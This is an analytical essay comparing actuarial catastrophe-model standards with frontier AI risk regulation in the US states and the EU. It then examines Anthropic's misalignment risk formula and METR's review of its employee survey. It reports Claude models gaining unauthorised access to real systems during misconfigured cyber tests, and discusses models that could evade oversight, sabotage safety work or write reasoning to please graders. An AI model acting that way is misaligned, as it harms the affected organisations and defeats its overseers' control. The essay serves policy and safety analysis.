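ASOP 38 is the Actuarial Standards Board's standard on catastrophe models. Under it, as under ASOP 56, actuaries should understand the basics of a model, judge whether it suits the purpose, and look at how its developers validated it. A Florida acceptance letter helps actuaries do some of this, but it covers only residential property in Florida, so it would be of little use in judging whether the same model suits a warehouse in Texas.

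ASOP 39, which the board adopted in 2000, covers how actuaries allow for catastrophes when they set prices. It treats past claims as the default starting point. The board considers this out of date, and in December 2024 it published a draft revision that treats historical data, catastrophe models and scenario analysis more equally. The draft also covers work other than pricing, such as testing whether an insurer has enough capital, and extends to extreme events such as cyber-attacks and terrorism.

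Several of the proposed duties address the problems that Andrew exposed. The actuary should take into account how much the estimate would change if it were based on a different period of history. If including or excluding one storm makes too much difference, they should consider changing the method. They should also consider whether events might interact, as when a second hurricane hits houses whose roofs are still covered with tarpaulins. And they should take into account the shortage of builders that can raise repair costs after a disaster.

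The draft recommends more caution with newer kinds of model. If the models for a hazard are not yet mature, the actuary should consider comparing several or working through specific scenarios. A scenario can be a written narrative without numbers, so an actuary could describe how one software flaw might shut down thousands of businesses without estimating the annual probability. The actuary should still be satisfied that the final cost estimate reflects a reasonable view of how often such events happen and how severe they are. The draft doesn't explain how to judge that for an event with no history.

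Comments on the draft closed on 1 June 2025. The revised standard would take effect four months after the board adopts it, and until then the version from 2000 continues to apply.

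## What AI laws require developers to file

Before an insurer can use a hurricane model in Florida, the state's commission checks the model against 38 written standards and sends experts to inspect the code. The main American and European laws on frontier AI are much less demanding. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require, or will soon require, the largest developers to report on catastrophic risk, but they mostly let each developer decide how to estimate it, and none requires a numerical estimate.

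### How California defines catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of the reporting duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

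The Act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
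- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This definition gives numbers for severity but not for probability. A developer that estimates a one in 10,000 chance per year of its model helping someone kill 1,000 people has to decide for itself whether that risk is "material".

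The definition also excludes some serious harms. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to black out a city and directs every stage of the attack. The damage could run to billions of dollars, but the gang's supervision seems to put the attack outside the second category. Because the Act counts only single incidents, 100 separate poisonings that each killed ten people wouldn't meet the definition either, even if the same model helped with all of them. A developer could therefore accurately report a very low catastrophic risk while expecting its model to do a lot of harm.

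### What California receives

A large developer must produce three kinds of risk document. The first is a public framework describing how it approaches ten topics, such as setting capability thresholds, using outsiders to assess risk, and managing the risk from models it uses internally. The developer must follow its framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

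The Act doesn't set a minimum standard for what developers promise in their frameworks. A developer that promises outside testing before every release breaks the law if it skips a test, but one that promises only to consider outside testing can skip it lawfully, so companies have a reason to promise less.

The second document is a transparency report, which the developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. It must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

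Developers publish both of these documents on their websites, where the state and the public can read them. They send the third directly to California's Office of Emergency Services. It summarizes any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, for example to write code or run experiments. Developers send a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the Office. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

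This third document most resembles the confidential summary that an insurer's actuary prepares for the state regulator. But the actuary has to give a range or a best estimate in dollars, and the regulator can demand the full report behind it. California receives a summary of whatever assessment the developer carried out. The Act requires the Office to review reports of serious safety incidents, which developers normally have 15 days to file, but it doesn't explicitly require anyone to review the summaries about internal use.

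### When a rating is false

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A large developer that breaks the rule faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

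This part of the Act bears most directly on whether an estimate is accurate, but it is hard to apply to a rating expressed in words. If a company publishes a rating of "very low" for a risk that its own researchers put at 3% a year in an internal memo, the Attorney General could argue that the rating misled the public. Without a written number, the Attorney General would have much less to compare the rating with. The rule might therefore discourage developers from quantifying risk even in private.

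The Attorney General would also have to find out about the memo. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is an advocacy group's view, but the Act's text largely supports it, because the Act doesn't provide for routine inspections or give the state a specific right to see the assessment behind a summary.

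The Act's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can go to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. So a researcher whose manager softened an assumption could report it, at least if the change made a public statement misleading. But reporting a manager's change is a much bigger step than asking for confidential advice, as an actuary can.

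In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law's general approach. They argue that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, so the state should let companies design their own risk management, then collect evidence about it and use that evidence to improve policy. They also think the government must verify what companies claim, and that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. That seems right, since the Act is far more specific about what companies must publish than about how anyone will check it.

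### New York's version

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the condition that legislators amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York's amended law and California's law require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. Large developers will also send New York confidential quarterly summaries of their internal assessments, according to PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *New York S 8828*. Under New York's law, developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under California's.

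A bigger difference is that New York's filings will go to a new AI office within its Department of Financial Services, which also regulates the state's insurers. The office will share enforcement with the Attorney General, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It can also make rules, and depending on how far that power extends, it might be able to specify what a risk assessment must contain. It could get advice on this from colleagues who already read actuarial opinions.

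An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act also required an annual audit by an independent third party, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version evidently dropped this requirement, because Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of Illinois's audit in New York or California law.

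### The Illinois audit

Illinois's governor signed the state's AI safety law in early July 2026. The law closely follows California's, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits starting in 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. Florida protects the secrets of its modelling firms in a similar way.

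The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks, disclosures and public statements. The report must explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, describe the audit's methods, and list the people who worked on the audit. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

That signature certifies compliance, and nobody has to sign the risk estimate. A developer could pass the audit by following a weak framework perfectly. The auditor may still have to consider the estimate, because the audit also covers the ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who found the memo with the 3% estimate would have trouble certifying a company that had told the public the risk was "very low".

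It is unclear how closely auditors will examine the risk estimates. The Act requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Accountants developed those standards for financial statements, and the standards give little guidance on whether a rating such as "very low" is misleading.

The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted version of the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Act doesn't give either a right to the unredacted version. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

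From 2027, large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and three people the state can contact. The first of the three must receive the government's questions about the law, but that role doesn't make them responsible for any estimate.

### The European model report

The European Union requires much more detail. Article 55 of its AI Act obliges companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act leaves most of the practical detail to a code of practice, which companies can sign voluntarily. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories get more legal certainty and a lighter administrative burden than companies that show compliance in other ways. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI,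 according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The city blackout would fall under cyberattacks even if the gang directed every step, because that category includes making such attacks easier for criminals.

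By the time a signatory puts a model on the European market, it must normally give the Commission's AI Office a model report. The report has to include:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an estimate of each systemic risk, with a justification
- all the test results that are relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test
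- the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems

The second item resembles the British rule that actuaries should highlight what would require someone to revisit a long-term decision. The developer can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it, so it cannot remove material merely to protect trade secrets. The public may get a summary with sensitive parts removed.

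For its most capable models, a developer must update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions, and explain how and why it changed. Unlike the similar duty in ASOP 41, the duty to explain falls on the company, so the company can't avoid it by giving the work to someone else.

The Code's rule on assumptions explicitly covers only those about how people will use the model. A developer that assumes its filters will stop 95% of dangerous requests would probably have to mention this when justifying its risk estimate or describing its safeguards. But the Code doesn't require the developer to list every assumption behind the estimate, or to identify who chose the 95% figure and on what evidence.

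### Whether words are enough

Signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. They can express the result in numbers, words or a mixture of the two. The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate" and a matrix that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact.

Suppose the AI Office receives that second rating. One official takes it to mean a 1% chance of €100 million in damage, and another a 10% chance of €10 billion. In millions of euros, the expected damage is

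$$0.01 \times 100 = 1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.10 \times 10{,}000 = 1{,}000$$

The two readings differ by a factor of 1,000. If the developer had written "1–2%" and "€1–2 billion", the expected damage would be between €10 million and €40 million, which differ by a factor of four. The true risk might still be far outside that range, but the officials would agree on what the developer had claimed and could compare it with the next report.

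The Code also requires "state-of-the-art" estimation methods, which it defines as going beyond the industry's accepted best practice. If good quantitative methods emerge, the AI Office might argue that developers have to use them, but that argument would be difficult to make because the Code explicitly allows developers to give their estimates in words.

The Code is stricter about forecasts of timing. In their frameworks, signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must justify the estimate, including its underlying assumptions and uncertainties.

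This forecast is useful because the AI Office can check it within a few years. Suppose that three times in a row, a developer gives a 10% chance of reaching the next tier within a year and then reaches it. If the forecasts were independent, this would happen to a well-calibrated forecaster about once in 1,000 tries. The AI Office would have good reason to distrust the developer's other probabilities, including probabilities of catastrophe that nobody can check.

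### Who decides what is acceptable

Under the Code, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable, but it sets the criteria for acceptability itself. For each of the four named risks, it defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. It can add risk estimates to the definitions but doesn't have to, so the tiers are mostly capability thresholds. The signatory has to justify why staying within them keeps the risk acceptable. By contrast, the law sets the one-in-two-hundred standard for European insurers.

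The developer has to judge a model's overall risk as well as each risk separately. Four independent risks that each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster add up to a chance of nearly 4%. But each judgement covers only one model, so the Code doesn't limit the combined risk from all developers' models.

The tiers must come with a safety margin for sources of error, such as tests that may have missed some of a model's capabilities and people who may get around its safeguards. The margin should also account for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, but a developer could check how often its earlier models were more capable than its tests had suggested.

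In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Code leaves too much to developers, because they decide which choices are worth disclosing and how much justification is enough. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, it was unclear whether it could have done it, and OpenAI counted these refusals as successes.

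If a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, counting refusals as successes gives a score of 70%, and counting them as failures gives 40%. If the tier begins at 50%, this choice decides whether the model is in it. OpenAI made the cautious choice and partly disclosed it. Martino Lena objects that OpenAI was not required to present it as a judgement call. She wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where such choices arise, so that developers have to explain each one and outsiders can compare them.

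Her proposal is similar in purpose to ASOP 41's rule that another actuary should be able to appraise the work. The proposal would be more useful than a general instruction to be transparent, because the AI Office would know which answers were missing.

### Outside tests and inside responsibilities

Signatories must normally have qualified, independent evaluators test their models in addition to running their own tests. A signatory can skip independent testing if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searches early but can't find a suitable evaluator, for example after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If it can't find an evaluator, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

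An independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially or be under its control. The developer must include any available evaluators' reports with its model report, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. These rules are stronger than anything in ASOP 56, under which an actuary "may consider" getting a review.

But testing a model is different from reviewing a risk estimate. An evaluator might find that a model can help a novice with 12 of the 20 steps in making a pathogen. To estimate the risk, the developer then has to judge how many people would try, how many would manage the other eight steps, and how many the police would catch before they finished. The Code doesn't require an outsider to check any of those judgements.

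It does address who is responsible inside the company. One way to comply is to put risk assessment under a senior executive who isn't also in charge of research or products. Equitable Life would not have met this condition while Roy Ranson was both its appointed actuary and chief executive.

Under the Code, neither that executive nor anyone else has to sign the model report. A report counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require.

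### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation.

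The Office quickly began using these powers, sending its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

These powers matter more for risk estimates than the Code's wording does. If a developer rates a risk as "moderate" in a model report without a convincing explanation, officials can ask for the underlying documents or test the model themselves. They may still struggle to show that the rating is wrong, because the Code doesn't define "moderate".

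### The four regimes compared

The table shows what each regime requires for the risk estimate itself.

| | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (audit from 2028) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer quantify the risk? | No | No | No | No. It must estimate probability and severity, but can use words |
| Must it disclose its assumptions? | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Partly. It must disclose assumptions about use and justify its estimates |
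| Must an outsider review the estimate? | No. It must disclose how far outsiders took part | No. Same disclosure as California | No. An outsider audits compliance with the law | No. Outsiders must normally test the model |
| Must a named person sign the estimate? | No | No | No. The lead auditor signs the audit report | No |

For the signed opinion on an American insurer's reserves, the answer to the first and last questions would be yes, and the confidential report behind it would do well on the second. The American rule for reserves does no better than the AI laws on the third question, because it doesn't require anyone else to review the actuary's work. The European rule on outside testing is stricter in this respect.

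### Proposals

Several proposals would change these answers, though none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three in the US Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably see how a developer arrives at its estimates.

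Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which leaked in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would presumably want to know how likely the catastrophe was, and a rating of "low" would not help much. Anthropic has promised to rewrite a provision that would override some state laws.

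Martino Lena notes a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considered acceptable risk and independent verification in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). The government doesn't have to follow any recommendations the committee makes.

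## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's review of them

Because the AI laws let developers choose how to estimate catastrophic risk, the quality of an estimate depends largely on the rules a company sets for itself. Anthropic's rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that it rewrote in February 2026. Version 3 introduced the risk report, a periodic assessment of the catastrophic risk from the company's models and safeguards. The first report is dated February 2026, and the second came out on 14 August.

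### What a report must contain

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in April requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover all the company's publicly available models. It must also cover any internal model that Anthropic thinks could pose significant risks beyond those in earlier reports, including any model that does large-scale research without human direction.

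For each threat, Anthropic must describe how the harm might happen, what its models can do, what safeguards it has, and how much risk remains after those safeguards. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also disclose where its safeguards changed or fell short of what the previous report described.

The policy uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, for harms such as the destabilisation of global systems, and doesn't adopt the figures for deaths and property damage in California's law. In February, however, Anthropic gave an example of the severity it had in mind for sabotage by AI models, which was raising the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more (for instance, from 2% to at least 3%).

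Anthropic rated the likelihood of the harms in words. Anthropic (2026) describes risk reports in its log of policy changes as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the February ratings were:

- "very low" for automated research and development
- "very low but not negligible" for sabotage, and for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons
- "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons

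Anthropic also summed up all four risks as "low", so the word sometimes includes risks that it calls "very low" elsewhere.

The wording became more awkward as the models improved. In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, it corrected the document accompanying two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the summary described alignment risk as "low" and a later section described it as "very low". The correct rating was "very low", but less than two months later, in its August report, Anthropic rated the risk as "low".

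### Who approves it and who can check it

Anthropic's specialists draft the report and collect comments from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. They share the report and the internal comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. The board and the Trust must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the same risk anyway.

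Anthropic's arrangement is better than Roy Ranson's dual role at Equitable Life, because other people produce the estimate and a second official has to approve it. But the chief executive and an employee still have the final say on an estimate that could delay the company's products.

Employees with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted report and can report violations of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Like the audit in Illinois, this check doesn't cover whether the risk estimates are right.

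The April policy guarantees a full outside review only for reports on "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Even then, the guarantee applies only if redactions prevent readers of the public version from meaningfully assessing the report's conclusions. A report published in full therefore wouldn't need an outside reviewer. This is partly reasonable, because anyone could criticise the full report, but critics wouldn't necessarily have the time or access to do it well.

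An amendment on 29 April gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The Trust did not request one for the August report, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, though Anthropic arranged for METR to review parts of it.

Under the April policy, neither the organisation conducting a full review nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. They receive a nearly unredacted report and have 30 days to comment on its evidence, its reasoning and the redactions in the public version. They can publish anything except confidential information. Anthropic calls this an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews.

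OpenAI has adopted safety cases for similar decisions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. The review before staff use is sensible, because an AI company may rely on a model internally long before the public can. Anthropic also reviews models at that stage, though the review is much shorter than the full risk report. The companies differ mainly in what outsiders can learn about approval. Anthropic's policy specifies which two officials decide, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have said publicly who approves a safety case or whether that person also runs the research or products it covers.

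### The misalignment formula

The August report is 186 pages long. In its most formal part, which covers misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. The analysis focuses on Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally.

Anthropic treats misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside a model. Honest mistakes aside, a computation is misaligned if it could plausibly affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for the model.

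The report considers eight ways this could lead to catastrophe. They broadly involve weakening safety research, influencing future models, escaping oversight, and interfering with other AI companies or governments.

As the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, Anthropic defines the total risk as the expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. It splits this into three parts:

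$$R = R_{\text{covered}} + R_{\text{other}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

The covered risk comes from misalignment that arises naturally and does harm in one of the eight ways. The next part is natural misalignment that does harm in some other way, and the last is misalignment that a person or an AI system deliberately created. Anthropic then divides the covered risk by type of misalignment, and calculates each type as a product:

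$$R_{\text{covered}} = \sum_{k} P_k \times H_k \times U_k$$

Here *P* is the probability that the misalignment occurs, *H* is the expected harm if it does, and *U* is the share of that harm that safeguards don't prevent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden flaw. If it does, the expected harm is equivalent to a 5% chance of a catastrophe, and safeguards would fail to prevent 30% of it. The risk from that flaw is then

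$$0.20 \times 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.003$$

or 0.3% of a catastrophe.

There are three types of covered misalignment. The first is known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think exists, for example because it has seen a model cheat on a difficult task. The other two are unknown and severe. The second, pervasive misalignment, would affect a model's behaviour across many situations, so testers should notice it. The third, context-dependent misalignment, would appear only in narrow circumstances that tests might miss.

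The August report rates the terms in words:

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low (rated together with harm) | Low (rated together with probability) | Low |

The breakdown is useful because a critic can dispute a particular term. For instance, thezvi rejects the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent harm from pervasive misalignment, arguing that if Anthropic hadn't noticed its model was misaligned in most situations, it would be unlikely to have the right safeguards in place.

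But nobody can multiply "high" by "low" without first choosing numbers. Suppose one reader takes "high" to mean 90%, "low" 10%, "very low" 1% and "somewhat low" 30%, and counts the unrated harm as one full catastrophe. The covered risk is then

$$(0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.1) + (0.01 \times 1 \times 0.3) + (0.1 \times 0.1) = 0.022$$

Another reader agrees about "high" and the unrated harm, but takes "low" to mean 1%, "very low" 0.01% and "somewhat low" 10%:

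$$(0.9 \times 0.01 \times 0.01) + (0.0001 \times 1 \times 0.1) + (0.01 \times 0.01) = 0.0002$$

The first reader considers the risk equivalent to about a one in 45 chance of a catastrophe, and the second about one in 5,000. They could both accept every rating in the table and still disagree about the risk by a factor of about 110.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have defined "very low", "low" and "medium" numerically. thezvi, who went through nearly the whole report, found no strict definition separating them and called the conclusion "kind of vibey" as a result. The section on biological weapons discusses some probabilities, with one in 50 per decade towards the high end for a catastrophe from a new kind of weapon, but readers can't tell from these what "low" means in the misalignment section.

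### What the formula leaves out

The formula is true by definition, so using it doesn't make an estimate accurate. The terms are hard to justify, and many of them rest on the same claim. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which it defines as the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If this is right, the lack of any observed severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the low ratings would lose their support if the claim were wrong.

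Suppose the argument gives a risk of one in 10,000 if the claim is true, but the risk would be 5% if it were false. Someone who is 90% sure of the claim should estimate

$$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.00509$$

This is about one in 200, roughly fifty times the risk that the argument gives when the claim is true. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the claim is wrong, so reducing the other terms further would barely change the total. Anthropic's confidence in this claim is therefore the most useful thing it could disclose.

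The evidence for the claim depends partly on models revealing their plans in their written reasoning. But Anthropic discloses in the same report that it accidentally let that reasoning influence rewards in about 2.7% of training episodes for Mythos 5 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. A model trained this way might learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. Anthropic thinks the mistake made Mythos Preview's reasoning less useful for monitoring.

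Anthropic analyses the parts of the risk outside the table in much less detail. It considers its eight pathways sufficient because they are the ones it came up with after thinking carefully about how misalignment might cause harm. It considers deliberate misalignment unlikely because few people would have a motive to create it and doing so undetected would be difficult. *making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls these arguments unsatisfying, though its author is glad that Anthropic tried to formalise the problem. That seems fair, since without the formula readers might not have noticed that the total depended on these two parts.

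### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic concluded from its claims that the covered risk was "very low", then rated the overall risk "low" out of caution. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. They were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. A wider search of about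 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

The fourth case happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main model in the February report. Anthropic didn't know about the incident when it rated the risk of sabotage by that model as "very low but not negligible". The incident weakens the argument that Anthropic would have noticed serious misbehaviour. thezvi makes a similar objection, pointing out that Anthropic discovered the unintended internet access only during a large review, prompted by OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident doesn't prove that the rating was wrong, though, since breaking into a system during a misconfigured test is far less serious than a catastrophe.

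Raising the rating was reasonable, because an estimate should allow for mistakes in the argument behind it. But Anthropic adjusted it at the end, so readers can't tell which terms in the formula the incidents should have changed. The most obvious candidates are the shares of harm that safeguards don't prevent, because those ratings depend on the assumption that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model.

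Anthropic's ratings are also inconsistent. It rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one source. As thezvi points out, the overall risk should therefore have been at least "low" even without the incidents, but Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". He would lean towards "medium".

The August report also corrected a February rating of the risk from biological weapons, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had discovered that filters meant to block dangerous requests had been off for some contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they had been off for eleven months. Readers can identify the assumption that failed, that the filters covered everyone they were supposed to cover. Publishing the correction was much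 better than what Mercer allegedly did when its staff found a wrong input in Alaska's pension valuation.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR reviewed a different part of the February report, the section on automated research and development. That section covers the risk that AI could speed up research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries, or that models with dangerous goals gain control of the technology. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models.

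METR describes an argument that starts from the claim that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, or come very close. AI research served as an early indicator for other fields because Anthropic understands it best. The final step is that if a model can't fully automate research, the risk from automated research is low for now.

Most of Anthropic's tests for the first step had become too easy to be informative. Earlier that February, Anthropic had written that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo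 (<50% chance)".

Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

This was not quite accurate, because one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought the correct description was that 15 people had put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one had not directly answered.

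### Why unanimity would not have helped

Suppose all 16 people had chosen the lowest answer immediately. Some might have thought the chance was 0.1% and others 45%, and the survey would have recorded the same result. The most anyone could conclude is that each employee's probability *p* was in the range

$$0 \le p < 0.5$$

A larger survey with the same options wouldn't narrow this range. If 1,000 employees all thought the chance was 40%, they would all choose "unlikely", but their estimate would still be 40%. Multiplying the answers together would also be a mistake, because the employees were all judging the same event. The product, 0.5<sup>16</sup> or about one in 65,000, is the chance that 16 independent coin flips all land heads.

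A high chance of replacing an entry-level researcher could still be compatible with a very low risk of catastrophe, because other things would also have to go wrong. If the first chance were 49%, and replacing such researchers led to a catastrophe one time in 1,000, the overall risk would be

$$0.49 \times 0.001 = 0.00049$$

or about one in 2,000. If it led to a catastrophe one time in ten, the risk would be 4.9%. The survey gives no information about this second number. In the August report, Anthropic said that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood for this threat.

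METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting employees enter any percentage. This would have shown what they believed, though not whether they were right. METR's experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people give calibrated answers about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical of people's guesses about the most a model could do with better tools when they had spent little time with the model.

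### The other problems METR found

The survey might also have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title mentioned the safety level at stake, and employees read at the start that Anthropic would use the survey as a main input for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

The follow-ups could have added to this bias, because Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied more risk. If three of the other eleven had misread the question and given answers that were too low, nobody would have checked with them. Employees might also feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it received only summaries of the conversations. It classed this as a minor issue, along with the small number of respondents.

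METR had more serious concerns about the rest of the argument. It thought AI research was probably a good early indicator for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to argue for this explicitly, for example by comparing how well models perform against experts in each field.

METR was also uncertain whether the risk could be called low just because the model couldn't fully automate research, since partial automation might be dangerous too. Suppose a team spends 90% of its time writing code, running experiments and analysing results, and 10% deciding what to study. If AI did the 90% almost instantly, the team could work up to ten times as fast, even though people still decided what to study.

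Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mainly because of evidence from outside the report. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR didn't consider that sufficient without its own tests and the record of public use.

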